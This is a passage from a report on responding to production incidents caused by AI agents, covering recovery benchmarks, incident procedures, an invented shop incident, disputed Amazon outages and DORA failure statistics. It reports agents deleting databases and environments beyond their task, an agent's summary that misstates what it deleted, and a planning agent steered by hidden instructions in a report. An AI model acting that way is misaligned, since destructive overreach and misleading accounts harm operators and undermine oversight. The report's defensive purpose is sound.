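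Databases may be even harder to repair automatically. Fu and colleagues cite another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

### When several faults overlap

In most benchmarks, the agent gets one incident at a time and is told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injected about 60 overlapping faults over an hour and left the agents to find them from alerts. The agents started work every two minutes, and the test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

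The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, with most of its points coming from grouping alerts and locating faults. In the main comparison, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not the strongest models available, and deliberately made faults more frequent than in normal operation. The low repair rate is therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would handle a single incident.

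The test is more useful for measuring whether responders make things worse. Tian and colleagues compared the share of user traffic that failed or ran slowly under each method with the share when nobody intervened. One method increased this share by 50.5%, while another reduced it by 22.6%. Some methods helped with one model and did harm with the other, so a team cannot assume that a responder will remain safe after a model upgrade.

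Two cases in the study had the same fault, a bad software image that called for a rollback. In one, an agent rolled the service back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first made two settings changes that didn't help and tried a patch that the system rejected. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the test was due to remove the fault, which was too late for the repair to count.

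Teams could avoid some of this searching by writing down the usual first step for each common fault. The two highest-scoring methods relied heavily on fixed rules. One used no language model and scored 33.5, more than most of the agents. But it increased service degradation by 11%, so fixed rules need checks too.

### Incident rules inside the agent

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, put the response inside the working agent instead of sending in a separate one. A developer writes rules in advance, and after each tool call the software checks any rules that apply to that tool. Each rule has three parts:

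- The **trigger** names the tool, such as the one that runs Python code.
- The **check** describes the incident in ordinary language, for example "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory".
- The **remediate** part gives the response, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed.

The agent itself checks the current state of the system and its own recent actions to decide whether the incident has happened. If it has, the agent carries out the response and abandons its original task. It then writes a guardrail, a new rule that blocks similar plans before they run. After the incident with the copied file, for example, the guardrail would block any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

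AIR detected more than 90% of the incidents in tests on a coding agent, an agent controlling a simulated robot, and a web-browsing agent, all using GPT-5. The researchers judged the outcomes by hand and based their rules on the benchmarks' lists of risks. A team writing its own rules would have to anticipate incidents without such a list.

| Agent | Time to check | Time to respond | Time to write a guardrail |
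|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Simulated robot | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

The agent pauses during the check, so it cannot make further harmful calls during these delays. But the check comes after the tool call, so it cannot prevent that call's effects. On harmless tasks, the checks made the robot and browser agents take about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues did not report this overhead for the code agent. They suggest checking only code that contains a risky command, such as one that deletes files.

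For the code agent, AIR was much better at detecting harm than at reversing it. Xiao and colleagues treated incidents in 18 of the 25 risk categories as irreversible and did not attempt a remedy. For example, the agent detected all eight incidents in which it had deleted sensitive files, but it had no copies to restore. A snapshot before each risky call would have made some of these incidents reversible.

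The guardrails prevented repeat incidents. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. This shows that the agent stopped repeating known mistakes, but because the tasks didn't change, it is weaker evidence that the agent would avoid new ones. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but none of these involved code.

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the rules, which detected 84.6% of incidents for the code agent. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous object. Others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no backup. A team should therefore try each repair on a test system before relying on it.

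### What operations products may do on their own

Amazon and Microsoft sell operations agents, AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent. Google's AI Operator can take some mitigating actions by itself, subject to the checks described earlier. However, most automated repair systems still either wait for a person's approval or follow narrow rules, according to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026).

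The same work argues that the harder problem is deciding whether any action is safe enough to take. It therefore gives the agent four options: carry out a repair, gather more evidence, hand the incident to a person, or do nothing. In SRE-Marathon, doing nothing would have served users better than several of the methods tested.

To judge what a recovery agent could damage, a buyer needs to know which credentials it holds, which commands it can run without approval, and whether it can reverse each one. The product's name and advertised level of autonomy don't provide this information. A read-only agent cannot break anything, but it also cannot stop a harmful agent. One compromise is to let the recovery agent pause other agents on its own, since a team can easily resume them, but require approval for restores and deletions.

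Evidence from real use is limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026), a review of 1,794 studies, lists dependable operations by agents among the main gaps in the research. Of the 1,003 studies whose type of evidence was clear from the abstract, only 15.8% used production data or live deployments. Balasubramanian worked alone and used a language model to screen the studies, so the exact share is uncertain.

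### Should the agent at fault repair its own damage?

The agent that caused the damage has some advantages in repairing it. It still has its plan and the results of its tool calls, so it can start immediately. Coding agents routinely correct their own mistakes when a test fails. The agent that emptied the Supabase database also stopped and reported what it had done, so its owner didn't have to work out the cause.

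However, the agent may still have the misunderstanding that led to the damage. If the shop's agent mistakes production for staging, its repair will start from the same error. It may also be wrong about which repairs are possible, as Replit's agent was about rollback.

AIR provides some evidence on how well agents repair their own damage. When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and let the agent decide what to do after an incident, the robot agent's repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0%, and the browser agent's from 97.7% to 76.6%. Both agents also took at least about 30% longer to respond. The same agent made the repairs with and without the written remedies, so the results favour providing them but do not show whether another agent would have done better.

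Asking an agent to fix a problem is risky when the agent may not have caused it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models reacted when someone wrongly blamed their finished work for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a correctly installed security certificate for a fault. The agent recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections and that it had no replacement, but it removed the certificate anyway and caused an outage.

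The agents could not check the accusation with the information they had, so they should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. The worst-performing model damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just completed than older work that came with saved evidence. This matters during an incident because responders usually suspect the newest change first. They should check the action log before telling an agent that it caused the fault.

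A new agent assigned to the repair starts without the old conversation, but it can still share some of the first agent's weaknesses. When Clark and colleagues injected disk errors, both STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's code in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. A second agent built on the same model may therefore reach the same wrong diagnosis through the same faulty reasoning.

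A second mistake during the recovery could do serious damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 reported coding-agent incidents as high or critical severity, though reports probably over-represent serious failures.

A team can reasonably let an agent repair its own work on a private branch or a disposable copy, where a failed attempt does little harm. In production, the team can keep the original agent paused, with its tools switched off, and ask it to list its changes. A separate responder can then compare that list with the action log and make the repair using the responder's own credentials. If the agent lists 2,900 deleted customers and the log shows 3,000, the responder should restore all 3,000.

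## Managing an incident an agent has caused

Recovery methods help only if the team knows who may stop the agent, who chooses the repair and who checks it. Teams already have procedures for this from ordinary outages, and official guidance on AI incidents mostly extends them. Japan's AI Safety Institute presents the advice in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) as an addition to NIST's. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, follows the same NIST functions in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks.

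Much of this guidance concerns attackers. The Coalition's six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as poisoned training data or malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice republished by New Business, recommends that response plans cover agent failures and loss of control as well as misuse.

### Which practices carry over

| Practice | With an agent | What changes |
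|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Carries over | Nothing, provided a person holds the role |
| On-call rota (the schedule of who answers alerts) | Needs an addition | Someone on duty can stop every agent |
| Runbook (written steps for a known problem) | Needs an addition | The first steps are to stop the agent and read its log |
| Severity levels | Fail if they count only visible harm | The agent's remaining access counts too |
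| Status updates | Carry over | Updates also state whether the agent has stopped |
| Blameless review | Needs an addition | The team also examines the agent's access and instructions |
| Recovery drills | Need an addition | The team practises while an agent is still making changes |

Google's rule that whoever declares an incident becomes commander works just as well when an agent is at fault. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample list of roles, the commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an engineer carries it out. The Coalition also recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to disable or roll back a system. An on-call engineer may be able to restart every server but have no way to stop an agent that a colleague started in another company's cloud. The on-call rota should therefore list each agent that can change production, its owner and how to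 stop it.

An ordinary runbook starts from a symptom, such as a full disk, and gives the usual remedy. An agent may have changed three systems, each with its own runbook, and the symptom may come from only one of them. A general runbook for incidents caused by agents can start with containment and the action log, then direct responders to the instructions for each system.

Teams often set severity by the number of customers affected so far, which underrates an agent that has broken one page but still holds a password to the main database. Teams can correct for this by rating the incident one level higher until the agent has stopped and they know what it could access. Responders may also not realise at first that an agent is involved. The AI Safety Institute notes that teams often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and find the link to AI only during analysis.

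The Institute also warns that a team that cannot locate a fault may shut down far more than necessary, and recommends isolating the smallest affected part. This is sensible for a service that customers depend on, but stopping the agent completely usually does less harm than letting it make changes for a few more minutes.

Some status updates have to go to regulators. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an AI incident may already trigger a duty to notify under the EU's NIS2 rules for essential services or its DORA rules for financial firms. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that an alliance of more than 120 organisations has proposed, but not yet adopted, a scheme in which participants would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them.

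The Coalition recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, along with practical tests of containment and recovery that measure response times. The practical tests matter more here, because a team won't learn from a discussion that a backup doesn't load. The team could run a test agent in a copy of production, let it delete a table, and time how long an engineer who did not build the agent takes to stop it and restore the data.

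### Choosing how to recover

One run of an agent can need several kinds of recovery, so the team should choose a method for each side effect. Once the agent has stopped, responders can take each change in the action log and work through four questions:

1. **Has anyone outside the team's systems received the change or acted on it?** If so, compensate, for example with a refund. If no compensation exists, limit the damage by replacing a leaked password or warning the people affected. Then continue, because the cause may still need repair.
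2. **Did the change delete or overwrite data?** If so, restore the data to a separate copy and move across only what the agent damaged.
3. **For code or settings, does an earlier version exist that works with today's data and keeps other people's work?** If so, roll back.
4. **Does none of these repair the fault?** Then fix forward.

The third question can take time to answer. While the team investigates, it can use a mitigation that is easy to reverse, such as switching off the broken feature. Repairs that stop ongoing harm come first, and refunds can usually wait until the team knows how many customers it owes.

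### An invented incident, minute by minute

Suppose the online shop's spring sale has ended, and Deniz, a developer, asks an agent to remove it from the site. The shop takes three orders a minute, one of them from a member who always gets 10% off. Hannah is on call, Owen maintains the checkout, and Ruth runs customer support.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent switches off all discounts, including the members' |
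| 14:02 | It deletes 900 vouchers, of which 650 are expired sale coupons and 250 are gift cards that customers have paid for |
| 14:04 | It releases new checkout code, which saves orders in a new format and crashes when anyone pays by gift card |
| 14:11 | An alert on failed checkouts reaches Hannah |
| 14:13 | She sees that an agent made the latest release, declares an incident, becomes commander and calls the other three |
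| 14:15 | Deniz pauses the agent, cancels its credentials, removes a job it had queued for 15:00 and saves its transcript |
| 14:18 | Owen switches off gift-card payments, which stops the crashes, and Ruth posts the first status update |
| 14:20 | Deniz finds all three changes in the action log, although the agent's summary mentions only "expired vouchers" |
| 14:22 | Owen **rolls back** the discount setting |
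| 14:25 | Hannah rules out the old checkout code because it cannot read the roughly 60 orders taken since 14:04, so Owen starts to **fix forward** |
| 14:26 | Deniz begins to **restore** a second database to its state just before 14:02 |
| 14:45 | Ruth posts a second update, saying that gift cards are safe but unavailable |
| 15:00 | Deniz finishes copying the 250 gift cards into the live database |
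| 15:05 | Owen releases the corrected checkout to 5% of customers, with gift-card payments on for them |
| 15:20 | Owen releases it to everyone |
| 15:30 | Ruth's team **compensates** the 22 members who paid full price by refunding the difference |
| 16:00 | Hannah runs the final checks and closes the incident |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment. Deniz paused the agent first, because it could have deleted more records while he copied files. Pausing first loses no evidence if the agent's files and transcript are kept.

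Copying only the gift cards leaves the expired coupons deleted and keeps any gift cards the shop has sold since 14:02. Restoring the whole database to its 14:02 state would have brought the coupons back and erased every order taken since then.

Hannah closes the incident only if all of these are true:

- The agent has made no calls since 14:15.
- Each of the 250 gift cards has its old balance, less anything its owner has spent since.
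- Gift cards sold after 14:02 are still in the database.
- A test order with a member's discount and a gift card goes through at the right price.
- The 22 refunds match the 22 overcharged orders.
- Failed checkouts have stayed at their usual level since 15:20.

A check that required only a normal failure rate would have passed at 14:18, when Owen switched off gift-card payments, even though the gift cards were still missing and members were still overpaying.

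### The review afterwards

The Coalition recommends holding the review within one or two weeks, but the team has to save the evidence on the day of the incident. The evidence includes the system prompt, the user's prompts, the model's version and settings, its raw output, and the log of its tool calls. The team should also keep copies of any documents the agent read. Otherwise, if someone corrects a wiki page that misled the agent, the reviewers will not see the version the agent read.

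Reviewers will want to know why the agent deleted the gift cards. Instead of relying on the agent's own explanation, they can ask why an agent removing a sale had permission to delete gift cards. Somebody granted that permission on a certain date and for some purpose, and perhaps nobody has reviewed it since. At PocketOS, this question would have led to a token that was meant for web domains but could also delete production volumes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar risk with a hypothetical purchasing agent, whose employer grants it broad access and checks its permissions only at first deployment.

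Engineers normally confirm a cause by reproducing the fault. The agencies warn that an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks the same, because of randomness in the model, differences in its context or changes in its environment. The team therefore has to repeat the task many times and count how often the fault occurs.

Suppose the agent deletes gift cards in 2 of 20 runs on a copy of the shop. The team rewrites the prompt and sees no deletions in another 20 runs. If the true rate were still 10%, the chance of 20 clean runs would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The team would need 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

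A permissions change is easier to test. The team can copy the original deletion request from the log and resend it with the agent's new credentials. The database should refuse it every time, whatever the model does.

Someone also has to be accountable for the change. In the shop, Deniz gave the agent its task, but someone else may have set its permissions. A blameless review can still assign each of them a correction with a deadline. It should not stop at "the agent made a mistake", because that doesn't identify anything to fix. The agencies recommend defining legal accountability and ownership of risks in written policy before an incident.

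Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. In a hypothetical case from the AI Safety Institute, a factory's planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and then ships goods at night. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the factory lacks the records to investigate further. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns providers responsibility for the model's robustness and basic safeguards, and customers responsibility for prompts, filters and incident detection. Before signing a contract, a customer should check that it will have access to the provider's logs.

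### The Amazon outages

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about AI's role in two sets of outages. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, summarises the newspaper's first account, which relied on unnamed employees. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system without human intervention. Four people said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted service for 13 hours in parts of mainland China.

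An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters in February 2026 that an outage had affected a cost-management service in December. In a public reply, Amazon named the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and said the outage was brief and affected one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to The Stack, Amazon explained that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

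Amazon has confirmed the outage and the access problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The deletion and the 13-hour duration have been reported but not confirmed by Amazon. Employees also told the *Financial Times* about an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

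Both explanations of the December outage could be right. An agent may have chosen a destructive plan, and the role may have given it the permissions to carry the plan out. A human engineer with that role could also have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

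The second dispute began in March 2026 and concerned Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that locked customers out of checkout. According to the *Financial Times*, a briefing note for an internal meeting had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

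Amazon denied adding any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg also cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That suggests some extra scrutiny but does not establish the specific rule. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless presents the senior reviews as fact.

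Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported on 3 November that Amazon had since changed its role guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. Earlier in the year, Jacobs had reported a company target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. The new emphasis may weaken the incentive to use an agent where it doesn't fit, but it does not require approval for changes. AllMind AI's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'*, a brief summary on a news aggregator, describes six separate principles for the retail division, one of which puts the ability to trace work to a person ahead of performance.

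### Approval before a change or reversal after it

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended having a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. The December outage, as reported, supports this, since a second engineer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a production environment.

By Amazon's account of the March incident, an engineer was positioned between the AI tool and the website but didn't stop the tool's bad advice from affecting the site. Amazon concluded that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Limiting that spread or rolling back quickly would have helped even though the engineer was wrong.

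Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, objects to relying on people to approve agents' actions again and again. Lyons interviewed him in June for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (2026). *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his prediction that people asked to do this will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He would still use human approval where it is absolutely necessary.

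Brandwine instead recommends giving each agent narrow permissions, automatic checks and its own identity, and holding the person who deployed it responsible for the result. He also describes agents that fixate on a destructive approach, such as deleting a database in order to upgrade it. Explaining in the prompt why this would cause an outage worked much better than simply forbidding it, he says, but the agent's permissions still need to be limited.

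Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers dropped manual checks. Brandwine's comparison with hospital alarms is an analogy rather than a measurement of people who approve agents' work, but it fits what developers say about their habits. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it.

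The number of approval requests greatly affects how carefully a reviewer can consider each one. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes and few changes get much thought. If only five of the changes need approval, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in half the time.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also propose different checks for different stakes. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, with a person's approval added for high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may overlook the same mistake, so a fixed rule or a tested rollback is often a better safeguard for the middle group. A team could divide the work like this:

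| Agent's action | Before the change | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private branch or disposable copy | No approval | Discard the work |
| Change a production setting or release code, with a tested rollback | Automatic checks, then a small share of traffic | Roll back automatically |
| Edit or delete customer records | Snapshot first, and approval above a set number of records | Restore the affected records |
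| Take payments or message customers | Hold in a queue until a person approves the batch | Compensate, often only in part |
| Delete a database, environment or backup, widen access, or publish private data | Approval by a named person who did not request the task | Recovery may be impossible |

A person approving an agent's action needs to see its actual effect, such as "deletes 250 paid gift cards", because the agent may describe the action as removing expired vouchers. If the rollback for a production setting fails in a drill, a person should have to approve changes to that setting until the team has fixed the rollback.

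## How often AI-assisted changes fail and how long recovery takes

How much approval and rollback capacity a team needs depends on how often its changes fail and how long recovery takes. The usual measures come from DORA, a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. These measures are based on releases, so they suit code written with AI help better than agents that act directly on live systems.

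### DORA's measures of failure and recovery

Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, lists five metrics. Two of them, change lead time and deployment frequency, describe how fast changes reach production. The other three concern failure:

change failure rate = deployments that need immediate intervention ÷ all deployments

rework rate = unplanned deployments made because of an incident ÷ all deployments

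failed deployment recovery time = time from a deployment's failure until the team has recovered from it

The intervention may be a rollback or a hotfix (a small, urgent release that fixes the fault). Suppose five of a team's 100 deployments fail. Engineers deal with two of the failures by switching off a feature flag and with the other three by releasing hotfixes, which are among the 100 deployments. The change failure rate is 5% and the rework rate is 3%.

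DORA added the rework rate in 2024 to test its idea that the change failure rate reflects how much work a team has to redo. The analyst firm RedMonk expects most teams to have a higher rework rate than change failure rate.

DORA combines the failure and rework rates into a measure of "instability", but it groups recovery time with the measures of speed. If DORA reports that instability rose, that means there were more failures or rework, but it doesn't show that recovery became slower.

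These metrics can also miss an agent's worst mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted the database without deploying anything, so the deletion would not have changed the company's failure rate.

### Doubling the number of deployments

If failures do not overlap, the time customers spend with a broken service is roughly

hours of disruption = deployments × change failure rate × average recovery time

Suppose a team starts using AI tools and goes from 100 to 200 deployments a month. Its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, and it still needs two hours to recover from each failure.

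| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 200 |
| Failed deployments | 5 | 12 |
| Hours of disruption | 10 | 24 |

Disruption rises by 140%, from 10 hours to 24, although the failure rate rises by only one percentage point. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of deployments, because 200 deployments at the old failure rate would have caused 20 hours of disruption. To get back to 10 hours, the team would have to recover from each failure in 50 minutes or cut its failure rate to 2.5%.

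InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to the extra volume.

### DORA's 2025 survey

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Respondents were asked to estimate the percentage of changes that degraded the service and needed a remedy, and the percentage of deployments that were unplanned fixes for bugs users could see.

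| Percentage of changes or deployments | Respondents reporting this failure rate | Respondents reporting this rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2% to 4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4% to 8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8% to 16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16% to 32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32% to 64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

The typical respondent put the failure rate between 8% and 16%, so the 5% in the example above would be better than average. About 21% said they usually restored service within an hour and 57% within a day, but 15% needed more than a week.

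DORA measured AI adoption by combining three answers about the previous three months: how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then estimated how outcomes would differ between two people with the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of adoption. The person with higher adoption tended to report more instability, faster delivery and better code.

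The effect of AI adoption on instability looks modest. DORA plots it on a standardised scale that ends at 0.20. A value of 0.1 on such a scale would usually mean that someone one standard deviation higher in AI adoption reports instability a tenth of a standard deviation higher. Converting that into percentage points of failed deployments would require more information. DORA has since published corrections to the report, but none alters this result.

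The 2024 survey had also linked AI adoption to instability, with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability for every 25% increase in adoption. It linked adoption to slightly slower delivery as well. By 2025, adoption was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. DORA checked whether heavy AI users suffered less from instability, for instance because they could fix faults faster, and found no evidence that they did.

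A survey like DORA's can show that heavier AI users report more failed releases, but not that AI caused them, because DORA questioned people once and did not follow teams as they adopted the tools. A company under pressure to release quickly might both push its engineers to use AI and test less. Respondents also estimate their failure rates from memory, and many will not know how often a colleague rolled back a change.

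The DORA survey also provides little evidence about agents, because 61% of respondents said they never used AI that works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. Agents have become much more common since the survey.

### What DORA added in 2026

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reuses the 2025 survey to help companies estimate their return on AI spending. It deducts what it calls an "instability tax" for the extra failures. In its worked example, a company loses $100,000 for every hour of downtime and takes four hours to recover from each failure:

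- before AI: 50 deployments × 5% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,000,000 a year
- after AI: 56 deployments × 6% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,344,000 a year

The $344,000 difference has since appeared in press coverage. InfoQ (2026) correctly describes the rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% as an assumption. DORA chose it as a sample input, and it is not a measured effect of AI. This assumed rise accounts for most of the difference, since the six extra deployments would have cost only $120,000 at the old failure rate.

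DORA also argues that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because its survey found that AI had a larger effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. This doesn't follow, because effectiveness is people's rating of their own work, instability reflects failed releases, and standardising the two measures doesn't convert either into hours.

DORA expects the extra failures to fade. It forecasts a temporary dip in performance while teams learn the tools and adapt their pipelines, followed by lasting gains. So far, the link between AI use and instability has persisted through two annual surveys.

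### Where the 242% figure comes from

Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering work, reported in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) that incidents per pull request had risen by 242.7%. Articles about AI coding often state this figure as 242%, and one blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), wrongly attributes it to DORA. The confusion may have arisen because Faros also published *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, an article that sets Faros' figures beside DORA's.

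Faros used records from the systems of 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use with the two quarters with the highest. It reported a measure only if at least six companies supplied data and the measure had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. These records avoid the survey's reliance on memory, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

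- **No comparison group.** AI use grew over the period, so the low quarters will mostly be the earlier ones. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as better recording of incidents, would also appear in the result.
- **Larger pull requests.** The average pull request grew by 51.3%. Faros acknowledges that it has not yet checked how much of the increase in incidents is due to size.
- **No link from incident to cause.** The ratio divides all incidents by all merged pull requests. It does not show that code written by AI caused the additional incidents.

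The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request also fits poorly with the rest of the report. Faros found that monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If both figures describe the same teams, those teams must have merged 54% fewer pull requests, but Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. The figures may come from different groups of companies, or the way Faros averaged them may explain the gap.

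Averaging teams' percentage changes can greatly distort the overall change in incidents per pull request. Suppose a large team goes from 10 incidents in 1,000 pull requests to 12 in 1,200, so its ratio stays at 1%. A small team goes from 1 incident in 100 pull requests to 6 in 100, a 500% increase. The average increase for the two teams is 250%, but their combined ratio rises only 38%, from 1% to about 1.4%. The average therefore greatly overstates the increase in risk for a typical pull request.

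The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents also lacks a comparison group, but it is easier to interpret and closer to what customers experience.

Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a team from AI's downsides. DORA thinks they do, while Faros found that teams with strong practices deteriorated as much as the others. Faros attributes the disagreement to DORA's use of surveys, because people may feel productive for months before the resulting incidents appear. That is plausible, but both organisations have a commercial interest. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools and the platforms DORA recommends, and Faros sells the kind of monitoring that it says surveys cannot replace.

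### Other measurements from 2026

CircleCI, whose product builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million automated runs, according to a summary of its report by the software consultancy Thoughtworks. On the main branch, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Teams took an average of 72 minutes to recover from a failed run.

A failed run usually means that a test caught a fault before it reached customers, so the 29.2% of runs that failed cannot be compared with a change failure rate. Similarly, the 72 minutes measure how long developers were held up, not how long a service was down. The figures suggest that teams' testing is under more strain than before, but they do not show whether more faults are getting past it.

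Other estimates vary widely. *The Velocity Trap* (2026), a personal blog post, cites a 23.5% rise in incidents per pull request, about a tenth of Faros's figure, but does not make clear how the rise was measured. A survey by Harness, which sells tools for deploying and rolling back software, found that very frequent AI users needed a rollback, hotfix or incident response for 22% of deployments. In DORA's survey, about a fifth of all respondents reported failure rates between 16% and 32%, a range that includes Harness's figure.

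Studies of open-source projects, such as the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, report smaller differences than Faros does. That study at least identifies which change each fix repaired. But a fix is not the same as an outage, and many open-source projects run no live service.

The surveys and records make it likely that teams using more AI have more failures in total, partly because they release more. The evidence that each change has become riskier is weaker, and there is no reliable figure for how much the risk has risen, if it has. There is even less evidence on how long recovery takes after a failure in production.

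### AI-written code, agents' actions and suspected causes

Discussions of AI failures often combine three kinds of event that need different evidence.

| Event | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A person releases code written with AI help | A developer accepts a suggested price calculation that breaks the checkout | Delivery records that mark which changes used AI |
| An agent changes a live system itself | The PocketOS deletion | An action log |
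| People suspect that AI caused an outage | The disputed outages at Amazon | A postmortem that traces the cause |

The DORA and Faros figures mostly concern the first row. In Faros's data, agents opened less than 1% of pull requests on their own initiative, so a team can infer little from a rise in incidents there about what would happen if it gave an agent a production password.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether AI contributed to an outage. Amazon disputes much of the reporting about its outages and says it has found no higher error rate with AI tools. Microsoft denied that agents had any part in its November outage.

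A confirmed link between an outage and AI-written code may be only weak evidence that AI makes changes more likely to fail. If 80% of a company's changes use AI and the tools have no effect on quality, about 80% of its failed changes will still involve AI. Investigators need to compare AI's share of failed changes with its share of successful ones. They also need to compare similar kinds of change, since developers may use AI more for routine edits than for risky ones.

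### Why incident collections give no failure rate

The main public evidence on changes that agents make themselves comes from collections of incidents. Wang and colleagues and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* each provide one, and Cyera, a company that sells data security, has another with 188 cases.

A failure rate needs two numbers:

failure rate = harmful agent runs ÷ all agent runs

A collection of 188 incidents provides a count of failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of agent runs, which nobody outside the companies that run agents has. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if the incidents came from a million runs, and about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The collection doesn't provide recovery times.

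Public reports give an incomplete count of harmful changes made by AI agents, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an agent and decides to tell others. A founder who loses a whole database may write about it, while a team that restores a table in ten minutes probably will not. Collections of public reports therefore tend to overrepresent spectacular failures and underrepresent successful recoveries. If a collection grows from one year to the next, the cause could be more accidents, more agents in use or more interest from journalists.

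The same bias affects percentages within a collection, including the high share of severe incidents that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* reported.

Incident collections are still useful for planning drills. For example, the PocketOS case shows that a forgotten token can give access to both a database and its backups, and any team can check for that problem without knowing how common it is.

A team can calculate how often its own agents' runs do harm, because its action logs record every run. The estimate will be rough at first. If 3 of 4,000 runs do harm, the observed rate is 0.075%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.22%.

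### What a team should measure about its own recovery

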